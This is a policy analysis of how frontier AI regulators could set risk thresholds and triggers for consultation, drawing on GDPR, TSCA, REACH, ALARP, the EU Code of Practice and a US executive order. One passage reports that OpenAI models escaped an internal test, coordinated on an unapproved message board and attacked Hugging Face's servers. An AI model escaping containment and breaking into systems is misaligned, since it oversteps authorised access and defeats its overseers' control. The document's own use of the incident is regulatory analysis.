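The simplest standard to state is a numerical limit on risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine how other industries use such limits and whether AI regulators could do the same. They define a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm. They propose no figure for AI and recommend that thresholds inform release decisions but not determine them, at least until risk estimates improve.

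Their examples show how far existing limits differ. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits cover an even wider range:

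| Regulator and activity | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1 million a year |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

The invented model's risk of 1 in 20,000 falls between the two British limits but is 50,000 times the Swiss limit for unacceptable risk. An AI regulator that copies a number from an established industry therefore still has to decide which industry AI resembles.

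The regulator would also have to specify which risks the limit covers. The US Federal Aviation Administration used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch. It later replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, roughly the sum of the old limits. If an AI law applied a limit of 1 in 10,000 to each scenario separately, a model with five scenarios at 1 in 20,000 would pass, although its total risk would be about 1 in 4,000.

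Larger disasters may also deserve a stricter limit. In the Dutch nuclear industry, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Such a rule gives very large accidents more weight than expected deaths alone would, which seems appropriate for harms that society couldn't easily recover from.

The main objection to a numerical limit is false precision, since the estimates rest largely on judgment. A developer that gets 1 in 9,000 can revisit its assumptions until it gets 1 in 12,000, and an outsider would struggle to prove the second figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues accept that unreliable estimates are the main limitation of risk thresholds and that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

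They reply that without a limit set in advance, a company can look at its estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. They add that regulators can check the estimates or make companies split them up, so that one group of assessors judges how likely terrorists are to acquire a pathogen and another judges how likely they are to release it. One option in the paper stops short of a ban and comes close to a residual risk trigger. A company that crosses the limit would have to notify the regulator, who might then have a veto or have to give permission.

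This last reply is persuasive for consultation. If an overestimate sends a harmless model to the regulator, it takes up some staff time and delays the release. An underestimate matters more because a dangerous model may get no review, so there is good reason to compare the limit with the pessimistic end of the range. The invented model would then go to the regulator if the limit were 1 in 10,000.

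Koessler and colleagues would give numerical risk estimates a smaller role, using them mainly to set limits on model capabilities. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push risk above that level without further safeguards. It would then base decisions mostly on tests of those capabilities, which are easier to check than a guess about what terrorists might do. However, a capability limit set this way can become outdated as attackers, defences and other models change.

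### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has used another approach since the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the common version, risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, the company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

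Under the British transport limits, the invented model's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 falls in this middle band. A second filter that raised the share of attacks stopped from 95 to 99 percent would cut the risk to 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, the filter would prevent expected harm of $400,000 a year. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the developer must install the filter unless it costs more than $4 million a year. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the developer would not have to install the filter, however little it cost, as long as the model's total benefits were large enough. At the pessimistic estimate of 1 in 5,000, the model exceeds the upper limit, and the developer couldn't release it until the risk came down.

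Critics say that ALARP is vague, leads to excessive caution and stifles innovation. It is vague, since a cost of ten times the benefit is only one possible reading of "grossly disproportionate". But it has the advantage of adapting as safeguards improve. A filter that is too expensive this year may be cheap next year, and the developer then has to add it without any change in the law.

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* uses this approach to interpret the EU's rules. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or manage power grids, to reduce residual risk to an acceptable level, but it gives no numbers for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Teichmann interprets this as a duty to reduce risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. That reading is plausible, but "acceptable" could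 also support a looser one, and the requirement doesn't apply to frontier models merely because they are highly capable.

### The developer's own criteria

The EU's Code of Practice largely lets developers of frontier models set their own standard for acceptable risk. A company that signs the safety chapter describes in its framework how it will apply that standard. It sets measurable risk tiers, mostly defined by a model's capabilities, explains why they are appropriate, and adds a safety margin for the limits of its evidence.

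Two signers could apply different criteria to the invented model and reach opposite decisions. If both accept a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, a company that uses its central estimate would release the model, while one whose safety margin covers the pessimistic estimate would not. Both could follow the Code, unless the AI Office persuaded one of them that its reasons were inadequate.

The case for this arrangement is that developers understand their models best and that nobody yet knows the right criteria. A developer also has to explain its choice, which gives the AI Office something to challenge. These are good reasons to let developers propose criteria, but weaker reasons to base a legal duty to consult on those criteria, because a developer that can choose the standard can choose one that its next model will meet.

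### The burden of proof and missing evidence

The verdicts on the invented model differ partly because the standards put the burden of proof on different people.

| Standard | Verdict on the invented model | Who must make the case | If evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable risk, TSCA | Probably release with restrictions | The EPA must make a finding | The gap is itself a ground for restrictions |
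| Unreasonable risk, RAISE as first passed | Unclear | Developer decides first; the state must show a violation | Release can go ahead unless the state acts |
| Benefit exceeds risk and no alternative, REACH | Refusal if a restricted version would do | The applicant | The application should fail |
| Benefit exceeds catastrophic risk, FRONTIER Act | Pass, possibly without safeguards | A licensed assessor judges the precautions | The assessor reports the limits of its review |
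| Fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 | Pass on the central estimate, fail on the pessimistic one | Depends on the law | No result without a default assumption |
| ALARP, with British transport limits | Pass once the developer adds affordable safeguards; fail on the pessimistic estimate | The developer | The developer can't show that it has done enough |
| Developer's criteria, EU Code | Depends on the company | The developer | The developer chooses a safety margin |

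An employer prosecuted under British law for failing to meet ALARP must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power instead puts the burden on the government, because the Secretary of Commerce must set out the factual basis for a finding of imminent catastrophic risk before issuing a final suspension order. This protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also means that a lack of evidence about a model's risks usually favours release.

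For frontier AI, the rule on missing evidence may matter more than the exact risk limit, because some evidence is nearly always missing. A trigger could borrow from the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) by requiring developers to consult the regulator when they can't give a credible upper bound for the risk, just as they would if the bound were too high.

But almost every developer would then have to consult about almost every frontier model, and the regulator would lose the time the trigger was supposed to save. One way to avoid this is to require an upper bound only for models that have already shown a dangerous capability in tests. If a model can't help with a biological weapon, its developer doesn't need a precise estimate of how well its biology filter works.

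### What experts think thresholds should measure

The best evidence on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Of the 379 specialists invited, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They came from academia, government, business and civil society, and rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 people.

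Participants wanted several kinds of threshold with different purposes. On average, they favoured thresholds based on capabilities (1.13) and risk (1.07), as well as red lines, meaning capabilities that no safeguard could make acceptable (1.01). They were close to neutral on thresholds based on training compute (0.28) and agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). These results count against a trigger based only on a compute figure such as 10²⁶ operations.

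The experts' views on risk thresholds resembled the ALARP system. They supported a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and a duty in between to add safeguards unless the costs are grossly disproportionate (0.90). They were less sure how to set the limits. They gave lukewarm support (about 0.6 each) to using expert opinion, limits in other industries and cost-benefit analysis, and did not support copying the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving.

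The participants also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold (1.44) and that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23). They gave only moderate support (0.62) to making thresholds numerical, and about a third of those who rated the idea were neutral.

The difference between two other results is the most relevant to consultation. Participants strongly agreed that a company should examine a model further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49, among the highest scores in the survey). The average score was 0.00 on whether exceeding the threshold should automatically rule out deployment.

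These results deserve some caution because the questionnaire never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds with Koessler, so the survey is not a fully independent test of its ideas. The experts answered two years ago, before any developer had reported a model with critical hacking ability.

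## What sets off the duty to consult

An acceptance standard has no effect until some event obliges a developer to consult the regulator. Under GDPR, an organisation must do so when it finds that a high risk remains. Under TSCA, planning to make or import a new chemical is enough, and the EU Code of Practice has a similar rule for AI models. Executive Order 14409 relies on the government finding that a model has dangerous abilities, but it creates no duty in the strict sense because developers take part voluntarily.

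### The company's own finding

Suppose a hospital wants to use facial recognition cameras to help staff find confused patients who wander off. The system would handle sensitive data on a large scale, so GDPR requires the hospital to write a data protection impact assessment first. In it, the hospital describes the system, explains why the cameras are needed, assesses the risks to patients and visitors, and lists its safeguards, such as deleting the images after an hour. If the hospital concludes that the risk is still high with these safeguards, it must consult the national data protection authority before switching the cameras on. Otherwise, it can go ahead without sending the authority its assessment.

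Article 36 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets the timetable. If the hospital's request arrives on 1 March, the authority has eight weeks, until 26 April, to send written advice. It can take another six weeks over a complicated case, until 7 June, but has to tell the hospital by 1 April and explain the delay. It can also pause these deadlines while it waits for information it has requested, so a consultation has no fixed maximum length. The authority has to advise the hospital only if it thinks the cameras would break the law, for example because the hospital has underestimated the risk or done too little to reduce it.

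Read literally, though, Article 36 bases the duty to consult on inherent risk. An organisation must consult if its assessment finds that a project would be high-risk "in the absence of measures" to make it safer, so the hospital would have to consult even if its safeguards were excellent. Since organisations have to write these assessments only for projects that are likely to be high-risk, most assessments would lead to a consultation.

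The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the regulation, instead tie the duty to the risk that remains after mitigation. Recital 84 refers to a high risk that the organisation cannot mitigate by appropriate measures, given the available technology and the cost. Recital 94 repeats the wording about the absence of safeguards but adds that the organisation must believe it can't reduce the risk by reasonable means. Regulators have adopted this reading. The Greek authority, the HDPA, cites both recitals and expects a request only where the organisation cannot adequately reduce a high risk. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in its *Prior Consultation* guidance that, in practice, organisations must consult if "residual high risks" remain after safeguards.

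This is the only workable reading, but it rests on recitals, which can help to interpret an EU law but cannot override its articles. The hypothetical AI model described earlier has an inherent risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and a residual risk of about 1 in 20,000. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, its developer would have to consult under the literal text of Article 36 but not under the regulators' interpretation. A legislature that wants a residual risk trigger should therefore write "after safeguards" into the operative text.

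The Greek authority also requires an organisation to describe the remaining high risks and their possible consequences in its request, explain why it can't reduce those risks to an acceptable level, and justify going ahead anyway. The hospital would have to state that its cameras will still be dangerous, that it can't fix them at a reasonable cost, and that it wants to use them regardless. Most legal departments would dislike admitting this to a regulator that can impose fines.

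### How often organisations consult

Very few organisations request prior consultation. *The requests for prior consultation* (Osiej and Czarnecki, 2020) reports figures that national authorities gave to a Polish data protection website, covering roughly the first two and a half years of GDPR, up to October 2020.

| Country | Requests for consultation | Fines imposed under GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 90 | 5 |
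| Croatia | 35 | Not given |
| Sweden | 30 | Not given |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 3 |
| Latvia | 5 | 2 |
| Iceland | 5 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 26 |
| Poland | None that led to advice | 9 |

Consultations may be rare simply because the rule works. An organisation that finds a high risk adds safeguards until the risk is no longer high, and then has no reason to consult. The Polish authority told Osiej and Czarnecki that consultation should be exceptional, because it is needed only when an organisation can't find any reasonable way to make its plan safe.

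That could explain low numbers everywhere, but not the differences between countries. Finland has about a fifteenth of Germany's population but had 90 times as many requests. It is hard to believe that Finnish organisations were planning 90 times as many dangerous uses of personal data.

Some of the gap may come from differences in what the two authorities counted. The Polish authority received a few letters headed "request for prior consultation" and found that they were ordinary questions about the law. It also turned down a formal request from October 2018 because the paperwork was incomplete. If the Finnish authority counted letters like these, its total of 90 would include many cases of a kind that Poland left out.

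Osiej and Czarnecki suggest two less innocent reasons: organisations assess their risks badly or not at all, and they are afraid of drawing the regulator's attention. They report from their practice in Poland that managers are reluctant to contact an authority that has shown it is willing to fine. The fines in the table only loosely fit this second explanation. Germany had many fines and one request, but Britain had fewer fines than Finland and only a ninth as many requests. Osiej and Czarnecki concede that they have too little data to show cause and effect, and that the effect could run the other way, with early advice in Finland preventing violations that would have led to fines.

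The evidence can't show how many cases organisations didn't declare, because an authority normally learns only of the ones they do. Still, a single request from all of Germany looks more like the result of avoidance or poor assessment than of a lack of risky projects. The figures are also six years old, so practice may have changed.

A similar rule for frontier AI would probably lead to even fewer consultations. There are few developers, a delay would cost each of them far more money than it would cost a hospital, and risk estimates are so uncertain that an honest company can often defend a figure below the limit. The regulator could go years without being consulted and not know whether the risks were actually low.

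Developers might be more willing to consult if they gained more from it. Osiej and Czarnecki describe the authority's answer as binding and argue that it nearly eliminates the risk of a later penalty, but Article 36 of GDPR provides only for "written advice". An AI law could promise that a developer that discloses its evidence fully and follows the regulator's advice will not be penalised for the decision to release. GDPR also lets governments override an organisation's judgment about whether to consult in some cases. National law can require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, such as social protection and public health, and Irish regulations can make consultation mandatory for listed types of data use.

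### A notice for every new product

TSCA avoids the problem of self-incrimination because the duty to file a premanufacture notice depends on whether the chemical is new. A company doesn't have to form an opinion about the risk, and it must file even if it is optimistic.

The results suggest how much a self-declared trigger might miss. The EPA completed roughly 260 notices a year between the 2016 amendments and April 2025, and 44 percent ended with restrictions on the chemical. The companies had all asked to market these chemicals, and presumably few would have volunteered that theirs was still dangerous after precautions. Some restrictions reflect missing data rather than a known hazard, so 44 percent of new chemicals aren't necessarily unsafe. To find the chemicals it restricted, the agency also had to review the third that it then allowed without restrictions.

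The trigger misses some chemicals and uses. The tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market when the inventory was set up in the 1970s never went through this review, and some substances made in small quantities qualify for a shorter one. A company that finds a new use for a known chemical has to notify the EPA only if the agency has already written a rule about that use.

For AI, the nearest equivalent is the Model Report under the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches that threshold or the developer learns that it will. A developer that has signed the chapter then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, describing the model, the risks the developer identified, its tests and safeguards,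 and any outside evaluations. The developer must also justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the safety margin it used and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

Organisations submit much of the same information in a GDPR consultation, but here every signer submits it for every covered model, even if the developer sees no problem. The AI Office can therefore disagree with a company that never admitted to a high risk. The number of reports should be manageable. If ten signers each release three new models a year, the office receives 30 reports.

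Timing is the main weakness. A premanufacture notice has to arrive 90 days before production, but a Model Report is due only by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides a shorter interim version. Millions of people may be using the model before the AI Office finishes reading the report. The Code also binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, although it remains subject to the AI Act itself.

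Both kinds of notice depend on a company's plan to sell something, which is a reasonable proxy for danger with chemicals but a poorer one with AI. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit discussed below, recounts how OpenAI models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent evaluators later found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. At least one of the models involved was unreleased. Because OpenAI was still testing, a trigger tied to release would not have set off a duty to consult.

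### A capability finding by government

Under Executive Order 14409, the government decides which models are dangerous enough to examine. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, consults the National Cyber Director and other officials, then determines how well a model must do on the classified hacking tests to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the Federal Register.

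A developer can start the process for a single model by asking the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can offer the government up to 30 days of access and help choose the trusted partners that get the model next. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, the same as TSCA's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

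The advantage over GDPR is that the people who set the threshold have no product to sell. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers and vulnerable systems that no AI company does. But the order's tests provide little information about how well the developer's safeguards work. Two models with the same hacking ability would both qualify, even if one had strict access controls and the other had none.

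The order's tests also cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service warned in July of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

The government has not published a count of the models it has examined. Protect Democracy notes that leading developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. If four companies took part and each released one model every two to four months, the government would receive 12 to 24 models a year.

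### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process, and they met the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with a group of AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources.

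Those sources told Axios that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" might include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order's hacking tests, but nobody outside the process can check. Officials from several offices review the models and have encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This is sensible for judging residual risk, because developers often finish their safeguards late, but it leaves little time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

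During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the framework limits employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict companies' internal use of unreleased models, which many earlier proposals ignored. They could also be government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders who might leak or steal a company's model. The full text would presumably settle this.

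The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. Sources told Axios that the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release.

There are practical reasons to exempt open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American closed ones, and a voluntary American process was never likely to attract Chinese developers. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. But the exemption gets residual risk backwards, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released, and users can strip out its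 safeguards. If open models catch up with today's closed ones, the exemption will cover some of the releases that most need a review.

Even the exempt companies may not welcome the exemption. Nolan reports that some developers of open models fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that these developers don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from the left and the right. On 3 August a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed freedom of information requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, and the criteria for granting or refusing access, but not the classified tests or thresholds.

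On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations urged President Trump to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, notes that the signers range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. The signers accept that the government may need to withhold some parts, but they worry that rules known only to the largest companies put smaller ones at a disadvantage, and that Congress can't sensibly write a law on the subject without seeing the existing system.

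Protect Democracy's more technical argument seems at least as strong. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face attack within about six weeks, but safety researchers can't find out whether the government's review tests for that kind of failure. They may therefore be duplicating its work or leaving a gap they assume the government covers. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the example of an administration that secretly names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other.

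The lawsuit has produced little so far. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported on 15 September that the government had released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October.

There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do badly on them. In a voluntary system, a developer that is unsure whether its model is covered can ask. But if the law punished companies for failing to consult, they would need a definition of a covered model in advance. A regulator could publish a description, such as "can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance", keep the test questions classified, and give a quick ruling to any developer that asks about its model.

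### A two-stage trigger

All of these triggers leave large gaps, but mostly different ones.

| Trigger | Catches | Misses | Cases sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finds high residual risk (GDPR) | Projects that their owners consider dangerous | Optimistic estimates; projects nobody assessed properly | By October 2020, 1 in Germany and 90 in Finland |
| Notice for every new product (TSCA) | New chemicals, whatever the company thinks of them | Chemicals already on the market; some new uses | About 260 a year |
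| Model Report (EU Code) | Signers' largest models, including ones they consider safe | Non-signers; harm before release or soon after it | Perhaps 30 a year |
| Government capability finding (Executive Order 14409) | Closed models with strong hacking ability | Developers that decline; open-weight models; weak safeguards | Perhaps 12 to 24 a year |

A two-stage design would combine them. In the first stage, a developer sends the regulator a short notice whenever tests show that a model has a listed dangerous capability, or can't rule it out. The notice contains the test results, the safeguards and the developer's range for the residual risk. The second stage is a full review, which the regulator opens if the top of that range exceeds the limit, if the developer can't give a credible upper bound, or if the regulator disputes the estimate and explains why. Under the GDPR, the authority can't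 dispute estimates this way in practice, because it doesn't normally see assessments that find a low risk.

Suppose developers release 40 frontier models in a year, and 15 of them show a dangerous capability. Four of those 15 have a residual risk above the limit. The developers admit this for one model and underestimate the risk of the other three. The regulator reads all 15 notices and disputes four of the estimates below the limit, two of them correctly.

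| Design | Files the regulator receives | Full reviews | Risky models that get a full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own finding | 1 | 1 | 1 of 4 |
| Two stages | 15 | 5 | 3 of 4 |
| Full review of every release | 40 | 40 | 4 of 4 |

The middle row depends on how well the regulator spots bad estimates. But checking four of the 14 low estimates at random would still find, on average, almost one of the three hidden cases. Some random checks would therefore be worthwhile, and they would give developers a reason to prepare every notice carefully.

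The recent disagreement between Anthropic and METR over whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research is a harder test. A trigger based on the developer's central estimate would not have led to consultation. If the list of dangerous capabilities included speeding up AI research, the two-stage design would have required a notice because Anthropic couldn't rule out the doubling, and METR's disagreement would have given the regulator grounds for a full review.

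The design would have done worse with the gap in Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons filters. Anthropic didn't know that its contractors' traffic bypassed the filters, so it would have reported in its notice that they were working, and the regulator would have had no reason to dispute this. The remedy is to require that the notice include evidence, such as logs from a recent check, that each safeguard runs on every route to the model.

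A requirement to file a notice shortly before release would also not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The developer should therefore have to file within a fixed time after the test result, whether or not it plans to release the model, which would give the regulator more time. OpenAI's Critical threshold already applies during development.

The capability threshold is probably unnecessary for the largest developers. Their newest models increasingly succeed at every test of dangerous capabilities, so the threshold would soon cover nearly all of them anyway. If there are only 40 releases a year, the regulator could ask for a notice about every one, since the EPA handles six times as many. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) goes further and recommends choosing developers for review rather than individual models. It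 argues that a system's abilities come from a combination of the underlying model, the computing power it uses and its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

A capability threshold is more useful for revised or adapted models. Developers revise their models constantly, and hundreds of smaller companies adapt existing ones. Treating each version as a new product would overwhelm the regulator with notices about trivial changes. A capability threshold would require notice only when a version can do something newly dangerous. It would miss a version with the same abilities but weaker safeguards, so removing an important safeguard should require notice too.

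Companies could still stay below either threshold, for instance by testing less thoroughly. The design also needs a short waiting period after the notice, perhaps the 30 days in the executive order. Otherwise, as with the Model Report, the public might already have a model by the time the regulator decides it needs a full review.

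## How companies could avoid the trigger

Even with a two-stage trigger, the regulator depends on what developers choose to test, count and report. As under GDPR, a developer that reports a high residual risk delays its own release and creates evidence against itself. For a model that would earn $3 billion a year, a 90-day review postpones about $740 million of revenue, and some customers may switch to a competitor permanently.

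Developers don't always follow this incentive. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest frontier model to strengthen its safeguards, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. But Anthropic set the length of the delay itself, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes it as a pause in general release, which leaves room for internal use and limited access. Even a cautious company would find it harder to volunteer for a review whose length and outcome somebody else controls.

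Some companies that avoid consultation are more to blame than others. In the canoe trip example, a teacher who leaves two non-swimmers off the risk assessment is lying. A school that sends two groups of 15 because the county's rule covers only groups of more than 25 is planning around the rule, which is legal. A teacher who trusts the weather forecast too much is just being optimistic. Fines can deter lying, but the county can stop schools from splitting groups only by rewriting its rule, and the optimistic teacher needs someone else to check the forecast.

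### Exemptions and withdrawals under TSCA

Under TSCA, a company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year can apply for a low-volume exemption from the full 90-day review. According to the EPA, exemption applications have review deadlines of 30 to 60 days. Between the 2016 amendments and April 2025, companies filed 2,657 exemption applications, nearly all for low volumes, and 2,694 full notices.

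Companies that apply for this exemption still go through a review, but a shorter one. The EPA can grant an exemption only if it finds that the chemical will not present an unreasonable risk, and it sometimes limits how the company uses or disposes of the chemical. It granted 79 percent of the applications it completed and denied 14 percent, and companies withdrew the rest. Denials ranged from none of 309 applications in fiscal year 2019 to 119 of 304 in 2022. The mix of chemicals may have changed, but a swing that large suggests that the agency's policy changed too, so the strictness of a legal exemption depends on the officials who run it.

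Companies withdrew a fifth of the full notices that the EPA completed, about 20 times as many as the agency blocked. The EPA's statistics don't give the reasons. Some companies probably lost interest in the product, but others may have withdrawn once they learned that a restriction was likely, which keeps an adverse finding off the record. An AI developer could do the same, then make a small change to the model and file again under a new name. The regulator should be able to keep the withdrawn file and finish its assessment.

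Companies also use confidentiality claims, which under TSCA let them keep a chemical's identity from the public as a trade secret if they can justify it. The EPA still sees the information and does its review, but outside scientists have a harder time noticing what the agency missed. Weakening that scrutiny would be a serious loss in AI, where outside evaluators such as METR have found some of the weaknesses in developers' estimates.

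### What German and EU checks found in REACH dossiers

Under REACH, a company can save money by staying in a lower tonnage band. The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and the long-term studies needed at high volumes are extensive and costly, according to the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR, 2018). A company that makes 99 tonnes a year can avoid some of these long-term studies. The German studies did not measure how often companies limit their volumes for this reason.

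A company can also leave out a required test by claiming a waiver, for example because the test is technically impossible or hardly anyone is exposed. Or it can use read-across, which means submitting test results for a similar substance and arguing that they apply to this one. Both are legal, and read-across spares laboratory animals, but both also let a company submit an argument instead of doing an expensive study.

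The most careful check of these arguments is *REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020), a BfR study for the German Environment Agency. It covered 2,053 dossiers for substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. For eight topics, such as harm to fertility and breakdown in the environment, the researchers checked whether each dossier contained the standard test or an accepted substitute. They then examined the waivers and substitutes in 500 randomly chosen dossiers.

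In the random sample, 45 percent of the entries met the requirements, 24 percent did not, and the researchers could not decide on the other 31 percent without deeper analysis. Toxicity to wildlife was a failing topic for 46 percent of the dossiers, so at least that many failed on one topic or more. In the full set of 2,053, standard tests on the substance itself supported only 12 percent of entries. Of the read-across arguments, 61 percent met the formal conditions and 17 percent failed, which is better than the method's reputation might suggest.

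These results do not establish that anyone broke the law, and Oertel and colleagues note that their categories differ from ECHA's legal ones. They checked whether a waiver or read-across argument met the formal conditions, not whether the science was sound, so some entries that passed may still be weak.

ECHA's own failure rates are much higher, mainly because it mostly picked dossiers that it already suspected of having gaps.

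| Check | Dossiers | Selection | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| German agencies, 1,000 tonnes or more | 1,814 | Broad survey | 32% of entries |
| German agencies, 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 500 | Random, from 2,053 | 24% of entries; at least 46% of dossiers |
| ECHA, 1,000 tonnes or more, 2008–2017 | 1,350 | Mostly suspected gaps | 69% of dossiers |
| ECHA, 100 to 1,000 tonnes, 2008–2017 | 430 | Mostly suspected gaps | 77% of dossiers |

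In the first row, the sample figures come from *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Müller and colleagues, 2017) and the failure rate comes from BfR. The ECHA figures are from ECHA's *Evaluation under REACH* (2018).

All these substances were already on the market, although REACH is supposed to follow the principle of "no data, no market". A company that filed a thin dossier could start selling immediately, and ECHA had checked fewer than one in ten of the dossiers in either band. If a thin dossier was checked, the company usually only had to supply the missing data. In 2017 ECHA followed up on 756 entries where it had demanded data or ruled on a proposed test, and found that 85 percent now met the requirements, so most companies could evidently comply when asked.

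In September 2019, EU member states agreed to raise the minimum share of dossiers that ECHA must check from 5 to 20 percent (European Commission, *Commission proposes to improve the compliance of chemical registration dossiers*, 2019). ECHA reached that target in 2023 (JD Supra). By the end of 2025 it had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5 percent of the total (CIRS Group, *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*).

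It is less clear that the dossiers got better. In 2017, ECHA completed 222 checks and drafted 151 decisions demanding more data, a rate of 68 percent. The rate was 74 percent in 2018, based on figures from the Food Packaging Forum, and 66 percent in 2024, based on figures in the National Law Review. But ECHA was still choosing dossiers that looked deficient, so a steady rate might only mean that it remained good at spotting them. ECHA would need another random sample to show whether dossiers in general have improved. This is another reason for the regulator to check some AI notices at random, since it otherwise can't know how many bad ones it misses.

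Many dossiers also went out of date. ECHA later cited a 2019 finding, reported by the Food Packaging Forum, that 55 percent of companies had no system for updating their registrations and 18 percent had breached their duty to update them. This was probably due more to neglect than to strategy, but for a frontier model, a neglected update could matter within weeks.

### The same tactics in AI

Most of these tactics have a counterpart in AI, but the evidence that developers use them to avoid oversight is thin.

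| Tactic | Nearest chemical example | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training just under a compute threshold | Staying in a lower tonnage band | Only possible |
| Many small updates | Registrations that nobody updates | Frequent updates are documented; using them to avoid review is only possible |
| Long internal use | None close | Risky internal use is documented; delaying release to avoid review is only possible |
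| Release to "trusted partners" first | Exemption for test marketing | Documented, but partly at the government's request |
| Generous credit for safeguards | Assuming that workers wear respirators | Documented at Anthropic, as an error that it disclosed |
| Selective tests | Waivers and read-across | Weak evidence is documented; deliberate selection is only possible |
| Company framework changed around a launch | None close | Documented at OpenAI, though the motive is disputed |

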